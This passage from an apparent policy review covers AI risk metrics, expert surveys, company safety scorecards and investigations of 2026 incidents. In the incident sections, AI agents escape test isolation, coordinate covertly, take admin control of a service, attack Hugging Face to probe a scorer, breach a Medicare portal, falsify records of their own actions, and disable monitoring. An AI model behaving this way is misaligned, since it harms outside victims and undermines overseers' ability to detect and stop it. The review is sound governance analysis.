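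Reach is also a problem because a model confined to a test environment has almost none. Mehta therefore requires a minimum reach value for very capable models but doesn't specify it. For a fully autonomous model trained with 10^27 operations, a minimum of 0.01 gives 10^25, well below the top tier, while a minimum of 0.05 puts the model in that tier. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside a test, so the strictness of their controls would have depended on the unspecified minimum.

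A company could also meet the testing requirement too easily. In the example, each hour worked by its own testers counts as 0.3, so it could make up the missing 412 weighted hours with about 1,370 more hours from its own staff, less than a month's work for nine people. Evaluation awareness could inflate the robustness score, since a model that recognises the tests could behave consistently well in them. Mehta expects companies to game the metrics, as banks gamed theirs, and suggests standard scoring tables and outside audits. He also concedes that the comparison with banking is imperfect, because AI capability has no equivalent of a balance sheet that auditors can check, and no central bank can step in after a dangerous model has spread.

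The rule about uncertainty could be adopted without the rest. Applied to METR's estimate for Anthropic, it would mean using the upper end of the interval, 2.8, which is well above the company's threshold of 2. Anthropic would then have to provide the stronger security and monitoring it had promised, unless better evidence brought the upper end below 2.

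## Expert surveys and scorecards of company practice

A regulator needs a standard to judge whether a company's safeguards or monitoring are adequate. Some researchers have looked for one by asking experts what AI companies should do. Others have listed good practices and graded the companies against them.

### What experts worry about

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The experts judged how much harm 24 kinds of AI risk would do over five years. For each risk in their own field, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100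 billion in financial losses, or comparably severe damage to something like democracy.

If governments and companies add no new measures against AI risks, the experts think 18 of the 24 risks each have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030. Their highest estimate is 21.5%, for dangerous capabilities. If governments and organisations make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts, the estimates fall to 12% for dangerous capabilities and from 17% to 7% for competitive racing between developers, but none falls below 5%.

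These reductions are the closest the survey comes to estimating what better governance would achieve, but they are weak evidence. Saeri and colleagues didn't specify the efforts, so one expert may have pictured a reporting rule and another a licensing system. They also didn't ask which measures would work. And people who rate a world with safeguards alongside one without will naturally give lower numbers to the one with safeguards.

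The percentages look high. A 10% chance for each of the 18 risks would imply an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe within five years if the risks were independent, but Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the figures this way, since catastrophes are probably correlated and some of the categories overlap. They also accept that AI risk specialists may be poorly calibrated, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may worry more than their peers. Of the 826 experts whose invitations they could track, 163 (20%) completed the survey. Other participants nominated themselves on a public form or came through professional networks.

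The experts agreed more clearly about who should act. For nearly all the risks, they assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They considered users and the wider public the most vulnerable. But who should be responsible is partly a moral question, on which experts have no special authority, and the survey didn't include the public.

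Foreign-policy experts doubt that governments will meet this responsibility in time. *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, by Brandt and Segal, reports predictions about 2035 collected by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Only 5% of respondents expect domestic institutions such as regulators and courts to keep up with AI. More than 70% think a serious accident is the most likely trigger for change. If they are right, strong rules will probably arrive only after the kind of harm that early governance is meant to prevent. But the survey is better evidence of these experts' pessimism than of what regulators could do if legislators gave them money and powers.

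### Which practices experts endorse

The best-known survey about company practices is older. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, wrote to 92 experts at AI companies, universities and civil-society groups, and 51 replied. "AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. The respondents rated 50 statements about what companies trying to build it should do. Five practices each won the agreement of 98%:

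- assessing risks before deployment;
- evaluating dangerous capabilities;
- having third parties audit models;
- restricting how people may use models;
- red teaming, another name for adversarial testing.

Even if all 41 people who did not respond disagreed with these practices, a majority of those invited, about 54%, would still support each one. The invitation list is a bigger concern, because it consisted of leading experts at AI companies and in AI governance, most of whom had already chosen to work on the problem.

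Schuett and colleagues report as their main finding that respondents, on average, agreed with all 50 statements. That is encouraging for anyone drafting a standard but of little help to a regulator who can enforce only five of them. Respondents could agree that a company should do something without weighing it against other measures. A more demanding survey would have required them to choose between, say, a month of outside testing and a month of work on security.

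*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) asked a broader group of 76 experts about the effectiveness of 27 measures from the research literature. The group included specialists in critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination and weapons of mass destruction as well as AI safety. They judged a broad range of the measures both effective and technically feasible, and stressed outside scrutiny, proactive evaluation and transparency. The two surveys therefore broadly agree, but both collected opinions and did not test whether an audited company does less harm than an unaudited one.

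### Scoring the safety frameworks

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has produced the most detailed ratings of company frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores 12 of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying, analysing, treating and governing risk.

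Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. These scores are low, but they are measured against a standard that Stelling and colleagues describe as aspirational. Their "peer ceiling" is a more useful figure. A company that matched the best score any competitor achieved on each criterion would get 54%, so most companies could improve a great deal by adopting practices their competitors already use.

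The gap between the ceiling and the median was widest in risk governance, where they were 75% and 20%. The median score for having an executive responsible for risk was 0%, though appointing one requires no scientific breakthrough. Seven of the 12 companies also scored 0% on internal audit. The ceiling was lowest, at 39%, for analysing risk, where the science is less developed. Regulators could reasonably demand good governance structures now and allow more time for precise risk estimates.

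A company can score well for having a process even if the process is bad. For example, a capability threshold that is far too high can score well if the framework describes it clearly. The scores are also becoming outdated. Stelling and colleagues graded the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which still contained a commitment to pause that the company has since abandoned. SaferAI has since updated its ratings, most recently in July 2026, so the percentages here may not match its current ones.

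### How one sentence earned 10%

One of the 65 criteria is whether a company expresses its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people", or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 10% on this criterion, the score for barely acknowledging it, because OpenAI doesn't state what probability of such harm it would accept.

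A more generous reader could give OpenAI 25%, the score for partly addressing the criterion, because it quantifies severity, which is half of what the criterion covers. Meta also got 10%, for hoping that its approach would encourage research on quantifying risks and benefits, and a numerical definition seems worth more than that. A stricter reader could give OpenAI 0%, since a severity without a probability isn't a risk tolerance. OpenAI could accept a 1% or a 50% chance of disaster without contradicting its definition.

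The strict reading fits the purpose of the criterion better, but a single choice like this hardly affects the total. If all 65 criteria counted equally, which they don't, raising this score from 10% to 25% would add about 0.2 points to OpenAI's overall result. Five similar changes would erase Anthropic's one-point lead, so the order of the top two means very little. Raising Cohere from 8% to Anthropic's level would take far more changes.

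### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers matters beyond frameworks, such as test results, whistleblowing and lobbying. The institute is a nonprofit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the Summer 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, using public documents and a questionnaire that five of the companies returned. Seven outside experts then gave the companies letter grades in six domains, each grading the domains they knew best. Each expert decided how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

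Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. Companies scored lowest on "existential safety", which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, and none got above a D+ in that domain.

The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, two months before the European Commission could enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose models, so Mistral's last place doesn't show that those rules are ineffective. Later editions will be a better test of them.

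Changes between editions also need careful interpretation. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) to a C, but its numerical score fell only from 2.31 to 2.28. Between the two editions the institute added a reviewer and two indicators, on military use and on safety incidents, and either could account for a change that small. xAI's fall from 1.17 to 0.65 is harder to explain this way, although this was also the first time the company did not return the questionnaire.

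### The White House commitments of 2023

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust, and Apple joined them in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided these into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company got a point if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed it had done what the indicator described. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

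The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The first figure must be right, because the other five companies each met at most two of the three indicators, so the average can't be above 21%. Some companies may protect their weights well but not say so publicly, since a detailed account would help thieves. But each of the three indicators was met by at least one company, so some disclosure is evidently possible.

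The best result, 92% for marking AI-generated audio and images, is inflated because companies that don't make audio or image generators got the points automatically. Among the eight that do, the average was 84%, still the highest for any commitment.

Even yes-or-no scoring involved a lot of judgement. The two scorers initially agreed on 75.6% of the 480 decisions. They awarded points in roughly half of the cases, so two people guessing at random would agree about half the time. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on vague promises, such as one to "empower" trust and safety teams. They recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company has kept them.

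Wang and colleagues also couldn't tell whether the commitments changed what companies did. A company that already tested its models in 2022 would score the same as one that started testing because of its commitment.

### Scoring transparency

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) focuses more narrowly on how much developers disclose. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, and the average was about 40 out of 100. IBM scored highest, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest.

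The average score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) was lower than in the previous edition, but companies did not necessarily become more secretive. The new edition added indicators, made several existing ones harder to satisfy, and scored four companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney. IBM's success shows that a large company can disclose a lot, but it is weaker evidence on whether a company whose models could help people make weapons should disclose as much.

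### Comparing the scorecards

The same company can look careless or conscientious depending on the scorecard:

| Company | Stelling and colleagues: framework | Future of Life Institute: overall score, out of 4.3 | Wang and colleagues: White House commitments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 34% | 2.66 | 80% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 2.28 | 83% |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 20% | 2.01 | 77% |
| Meta | 21% | 1.32 | 67% |
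| Microsoft | 18% | Not graded | 73% |
| Nvidia | 16% | Not graded | 50% |
| xAI | 16% | 0.65 | Not a signatory |
| Cohere | 8% | Not graded | 43% |

Anthropic's scores of 34% and 80% don't conflict, because they measure different things. Stelling and colleagues assessed whether its framework would meet the standards of an industry like aviation, and gave it 34%. Wang and colleagues assessed whether the company had done the fairly modest things it promised, and gave it 80%. A minister could quote the 80% to argue that voluntary measures work, and an opponent could respond with the 34%.

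The three scorecards agree that Anthropic and OpenAI are ahead, but this is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent studies. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its own grades on frameworks. All three scorecards also depend heavily on what companies publish, which favours companies with the staff and inclination to publish a lot.

### Endorsed in surveys, rarely evidenced by companies

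The practices that nearly every expert endorsed in 2023 can be compared with what the scorecards later found.

| Practice endorsed by 98% of respondents | What companies could show |
| --- | --- |
| Assessing risks before deployment | No framework gave probability or severity scores for the routes to harm it described (Stelling and colleagues) |
| Evaluating dangerous capabilities | Seven of 12 frameworks scored 10% or less on how often to run the tests (Stelling and colleagues) |
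| Third-party audits | Two of 12 frameworks described outside checks on safeguards against misuse, and both left them optional (Stelling and colleagues) |
| Restricting how people use models | No framework scored above 10% for measurable targets, such as a maximum rate of successful jailbreaks (Stelling and colleagues) |
| Red teaming | Two of 16 companies showed that they had covered all the risks they had promised to (Wang and colleagues) |

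Part of this gap arises because the survey question was whether companies should evaluate dangerous capabilities at all, while the scorecard criterion was whether they had committed to a schedule for doing so. Almost all frontier developers run such tests, and a respondent who favoured testing in general might have been less keen on a fixed timetable.

The rest of the gap could mean that companies don't follow the practices or that they follow them without saying so. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor safety work. For a regulator, the two are almost equally unsatisfactory, because the public has little reason to trust a safeguard that no outsider can confirm. But a company that hides good work needs a confidential way to prove it, while the others need to adopt the practices.

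### Published text and actual conduct

A company with a good framework can still behave badly. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. An early draft of the framework also contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's cyberattack thresholds when it was released in July 2025. The final version, published the next month, no longer contained them.

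The Future of Life Institute gave Meta's whistleblowing policy a reasonably good score but found that the company had enforced a non-disparagement agreement. An employee deciding whether to report a danger would probably pay more attention to the enforcement than to the policy.

Scorecards also miss what nobody has yet made public. OpenAI received the highest grade for risk assessment in the AI Safety Index, a C+, based on evidence collected up to five weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face. A C+ is hardly an endorsement, but the institute's written advice was a better warning than the grade, because it had advised OpenAI to assess the risks of using models internally before doing so widely.

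*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that public disclosure can't solve this problem alone, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. It proposes giving outside auditors deep and secure access to non-public information, and defines four levels of assurance. The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and the highest is continuous checking that would hold up against attempts at deception. Graders could then report how much they had been able to see, which is missing from all the company scores above.

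### Graders with a stake

Most of the organisations that grade AI companies also want stricter safety rules. The Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI risk, and its panel includes the founder of Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation. One indicator in the institute's scorecard records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. That is a political position, and a company could reject it and still test its models carefully. Another indicator records whether a company filled in the institute's questionnaire.

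The field is also small, and the same people and organisations sometimes have more than one role in it. The contact address for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* is at the Future of Life Institute, so one organisation has been involved both in surveying experts on good practice and in grading companies on it. SaferAI helped G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, write its framework, and then ranked it third of 12. Wan and colleagues disclose that Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finalised the scores, and that a colleague reviewed his contributions.

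None of this shows that a grader cheated, and people with no interest in AI safety probably wouldn't read hundreds of pages of company policy. The best protection is to let readers check the work. Stelling and colleagues published a quotation and their reasoning for each of their 780 scores, so readers can dispute OpenAI's 10%. The Future of Life Institute publishes its evidence but keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a panel that gave a C agreed on it or split between a B and a D.

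## Investigations of the 2026 incidents

The incidents of 2026 provide a different kind of evidence from scorecards, because investigators could reconstruct what models and staff did when something went wrong. The main cases are these:

- On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and took data that was not public.
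- From 11 to 13 July, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of hacking ability.
- On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had accessed the systems of three outside organisations during tests, as the law firm Sibenco notes. Tests of Meta's and Google's models also led to breaches of outside organisations.
- On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed unsanctioned actions by models in its own tests. It found them in 10 of 122 test runs.

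### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI had switched off the agents' usual safeguards for the test, which left isolation as the main protection for everyone else. OpenAI's technical report describes several earlier signs that the isolation was failing:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and using the internet when it wasn't allowed to.
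- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test and found that the agents had turned a shared software service into a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On 5 July, after the service crashed, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline and fixed the weaknesses they knew about.
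- On 7 July, hacking tests resumed. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

Four days later, the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

Detection partly worked, since the monitoring tool raised the alarm two weeks before the attack. Staff could have stopped the test, but they apparently had no clear rule for when to do so, and what they learned didn't reach the people who might have seen its significance. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed or failed to act on these warning signs. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of them could have triggered an earlier response.

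Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did and, as the blogger Dubach recounts, cut off access on 13 July. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and had reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to agents misbehaving inside its network. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and realised that the two companies might be investigating the same incident.

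OpenAI then took ten days to stop everything, even though it ran these models itself and wanted them stopped. Staff began shutting down the test about five and a half hours after the alert. By 23 July they had reported that all work with the research model's family was shut down, but they later found another version in use and shut it down on 29 July. A government that orders a shutdown therefore shouldn't assume that the company can carry it out within hours.

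OpenAI is now writing rules on which behaviour staff must escalate and who may pause or end the work. It is also building a system to end tests automatically if nobody responds to an alert. It claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but it is the company's assessment of its own monitoring.

### What the outside investigators could check

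Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is the best outside evidence on why the agents attacked. Roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test, and they looked for a way to fool the automated scorer. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The agents were worried about a check that, as far as METR knows, OpenAI had never put in place.

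OpenAI originally planned for the investigators to stay two days. It invited them back twice, the second time to give them more complete data after they pointed out gaps. They received over a thousand unredacted transcripts, far more than an outsider normally sees.

The terms still limited what the investigators could find out. OpenAI set the dates in scope, and the investigators concentrated on 7 to 13 July. They studied the agents' behaviour, so their report contains little about why staff let the test continue on 27 June. OpenAI's own inquiry and its planned fixes were also out of scope. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although METR reports that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted.

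The evidence was hard to work with. The investigators had so much of it that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified small parts of the record of their own actions.

METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for its experiments. It stands by its conclusions but admits that, while drafting, it was aware that companies might stop inviting investigators if the experience went badly for them. METR deserves credit for admitting this, but any investigator who needs a company's invitation will feel the same pressure.

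The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to also establish root causes, such as whether particular training runs rewarded the misbehaviour, and to determine whether the developer's fixes would work. METR thinks this could take weeks or months and suggests publishing the basic facts sooner.

Early accounts need checking. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that OpenAI blamed GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable pre-release model. OpenAI's August report describes the second model as a research prototype that the company never intended to release, and attributes most of the attack to it. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach lists further changes, including OpenAI's later disclosure that agents had made limited use of four accounts on other outside services. He argues that such corrections are healthy as long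 as companies date them and explain what changed.

### The Medicare portal

The agent that broke into the Medicare portal had been researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of messages that the Australian government released on 23 November. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare.

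The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) reports that OpenAI sent its email about the breach to an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked only once a day. They saw the email almost 36 hours later. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute didn't hear of the breach until nine days after the email was sent. OpenAI had better ways to reach the government. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, about a week before the government received formal notice.

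OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct consequences minor. The breach matters more as a test of detection and disclosure. OpenAI missed it for almost two months, found it only by searching old records, and then took another month to tell the victim.

### How long the victims waited

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
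| --- | --- | --- |
| Event | 11–13 July | 19 June |
| Discovery by OpenAI | Alert on 19 July; link to Hugging Face found on 20 July | By 12 August |
| Notice to those affected | 20 July | 10 September |
| Public disclosure | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI | September |

Some reports date the Medicare breach to 18 June, the date in the United States at the time, which would make the delay 84 days. In Australian time, the breach happened on 19 June and the delay was 83 days.

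California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and a proposal would set a 48-hour limit. Both limits are useful benchmarks for these two breaches, although the breaches may not meet California's definition and its law requires a report to the state, not to the victim.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time from event to notice | 9 days | 83 days |
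| 15 days from the event | Met | Missed by 68 days |
| 48 hours from the event | Missed by 7 days | Missed by 81 days |
| Time from discovery to notice | About a day | At least 29 days |
| 15 days from discovery | Met | Missed by at least 14 days |
| 48 hours from discovery | Met | Missed by at least 27 days |

If the reporting deadline runs from discovery, a company that doesn't monitor its agents may never have to report anything. If OpenAI had emailed Services Australia on the day it recorded the breach, it would have met a 48-hour limit even though the victim had waited 54 days. But a deadline that runs from the event can pass before anyone knows there is something to report. OpenAI would have missed either limit before its review found the Medicare case, which would give a company a reason not to search its old records. It seems better to run the deadline from discovery and impose a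 separate duty to monitor, with the dates of the event and its discovery in the report so that a regulator can see how long detection took.

"Discovery" also needs a definition. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff knew that agents were misusing an internal system, but the July attack had not yet harmed any outsider. If the law had required reports of near misses, a 48-hour limit would have expired on 29 June, 12 days before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. A 15-day limit would have expired on 12 July, when the attack was already under way.

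OpenAI told Hugging Face quickly but was slow to tell Services Australia, possibly because Hugging Face had already gone public and was looking for the attacker, while nobody in Australia knew that anything had happened. The Medicare breach was also less serious. Whatever the reason, the voluntary system worked worse for Services Australia, which depended on it more.

### Tests at other companies and by outside testers

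The isolation failure at Anthropic was simpler. The models had unintended internet access, so checking the test's settings beforehand might have prevented the breaches. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) traces the misconfigured tests to April, at least three months before Anthropic disclosed them. The disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's, which suggests that the Hugging Face breach may have prompted Anthropic to investigate.

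Developers also depend on the precautions taken by outside testers. Dubach notes that OpenAI distinguished the Hugging Face breach from incidents involving AISI and Irregular, the security company that later tested Astra. Experts favour outside testing more than almost any other practice, but each outside tester is another place from which a model can escape. A developer could reduce that risk by agreeing in advance how the tester will isolate the model, who can stop a test and how soon the tester must report a problem.

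### Were these only test errors?

The developers say the models were trying hard to complete a task. OpenAI describes the attack on Hugging Face as an unintended byproduct of models trying to solve the evaluation, in conditions unlike those its customers encounter. Hugging Face largely agreed. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's own report, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

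Sceptics can call the incidents test errors. Willison files his posts on the breach under "accidental cyberattacks". OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent, given some agents impossible tasks and removed their safeguards, and the test environment failed to contain them. On this reading, the breach is evidence of careless engineering, but weak evidence of how AI will behave in ordinary use. The Anthropic case fits this reading well.

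A leaky test explains how the agents were able to attack Hugging Face but not why they chose to. METR found that they recognised the attack was outside their assigned task and joined in anyway. The Medicare case is harder still to dismiss, because that agent had a research task and wasn't taking a hacking test. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, also cites a press report of an AI assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The harm was trivial, but the assistant was handling an ordinary user's everyday request.

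One of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot". Whether it was a warning about AI or about sloppy testing matters a great deal for forecasting, but less for deciding what to require now. In either case, companies will have to test more dangerous models than these, and outsiders need protection from the tests.

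### How common such incidents are

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that, according to California's complaint, OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These are OpenAI's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. If they all came from the billions of runs OpenAI reviewed, the rate would be below one in ten million. AISI's rate of 10 in 122, about 8%, is roughly a million times higher.

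Neither figure measures the risk in ordinary use. Many of OpenAI's runs probably offered little opportunity to attack anyone, and a search of old records can miss a lot. AISI presumably tests models in situations where it expects trouble. Its sample is also so small that, even if the runs were independent, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 14%.

Case reports also over-represent incidents that somebody noticed and chose to disclose. Hugging Face had its own logs of more than 17,000 actions, so outsiders could compare OpenAI's account with the victim's. Most incidents inside a company leave no second set of records. The alert of 27 June became public only because a disaster followed, and companies may have had many similar alerts that led to nothing. Regulators could learn from such near misses, as they do in aviation, if somebody collected them.

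### The training pauses

After its two-week pause in August, OpenAI stopped more of its work in September. According to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent in a training run contacted an outside chatbot on 20 September, despite controls meant to prevent it. OpenAI then announced that it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer. OpenAI promised to resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. It released a new flagship model in November, so it had presumably resumed at least some of the paused work by then.

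Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) reports that the company halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

Like the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, these pauses show that companies will sometimes stop work voluntarily. But OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to restart. On 7 July, two days after discovering that agents had taken over an internal system, it had also judged that it was safe to restart, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

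Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI also disclosed in early October that agents it had deployed internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A company that relies on monitoring to decide when to stop needs to prevent its agents from interfering with that monitoring.

### Australia's Rapid Review

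Albanese commissioned a Rapid Review after learning of the Medicare breach, and on 10 November his government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes the third, which is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The reports would cover misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents caused by agents, a broader duty than the American states impose.

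The review also suggests a new "failure to prevent" offence. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* explains that a company would commit this offence if a model it had developed caused harm and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* reports that it isn't clear whether the Medicare breach broke any existing law. The federal police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

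A criminal offence could discourage the kind of search that uncovered the breach, since a company that looks through its records may find evidence against itself. The fourth recommendation partly addresses this. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as a proposal to explore limits on how officials may use what companies disclose about incidents and vulnerabilities. Parliament's AI committee worked out a version of these limits in its final report. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) explains that regulators couldn't base penalties on information a company had been obliged to report, but they could investigate independently and penalise what they found. That seems a fair compromise, because it protects honest reporting without giving immunity to companies that report.

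The government has published the recommendations but not the findings, apparently for reasons of national security, so outsiders can't judge whether the recommendations follow from the findings. Services Australia helped run the review even though its unread inbox had added to the delay, so it was investigating itself, much as OpenAI had.

The government plans to legislate for a new regulator, independent evaluation of models and rapid notification of incidents, but it hasn't yet specified a deadline or the size of the penalties. Some companies might not resist the plan. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the committee that the company would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents.

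### Britain's response

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee cited the incidents in *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026. The Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* lists ten gaps that the committee found in British safeguards, including the lack of mandatory reporting of incidents and near misses. The committee wants a regulator, separate from AISI, that could block a release and also pause dangerous training and testing, the stage at which OpenAI's agents caused damage.

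In late November, a major cyberattack hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said the attackers had used AI tools. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that there was no evidence of stolen personal data and that investigations were continuing. If Burnham is right, people misused AI tools, and better isolation of developers' tests wouldn't have prevented the attack.

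### Lawsuits and the FTC probe

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), his office called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. The decision of 27 June is strong evidence for this claim. OpenAI could reply that it had fixed the known weaknesses before tests resumed, and that the agents then found a new one.

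Bonta claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance. He didn't bring a separate claim under SB 53, perhaps because the breach fits that law's definition of a critical safety incident poorly. He seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 between them, a trivial sum for OpenAI, though the court could count them differently. The other remedies matter more. A judge could order OpenAI to change how it tests models and to give up profits from unlawful practices. The case could also force OpenAI to hand over internal documents about the decisions that METR's investigation didn't cover.

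OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Other companies' disclosures support his claim that the problem is widespread, but they don't settle whether OpenAI took reasonable care.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection and competition agency, is investigating the industry more broadly. Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that an official confirmed the probe on 30 September. Axios reported that the probe began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, so the breach can't have been its original cause.

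A few days before California sued, the advocacy group Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed their own suit against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX, according to the Russian trade publication Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*. The nonprofits argue that the companies can't adequately control the systems they are building, and they want development suspended. California is asking for much less, and its claims are easier to tie to specific acts by one company.

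## Histories of other regulated industries

Legislators have had to regulate dangerous products before without fully understanding them. The histories of drugs, aviation, nuclear power and corporate auditing are especially useful because each field has tried a measure that some people now propose for AI: approval before sale for drugs, confidential reporting of near misses in aviation, inspection by the industry's own organisation in nuclear power, and compulsory audits for companies.

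### Drug approval

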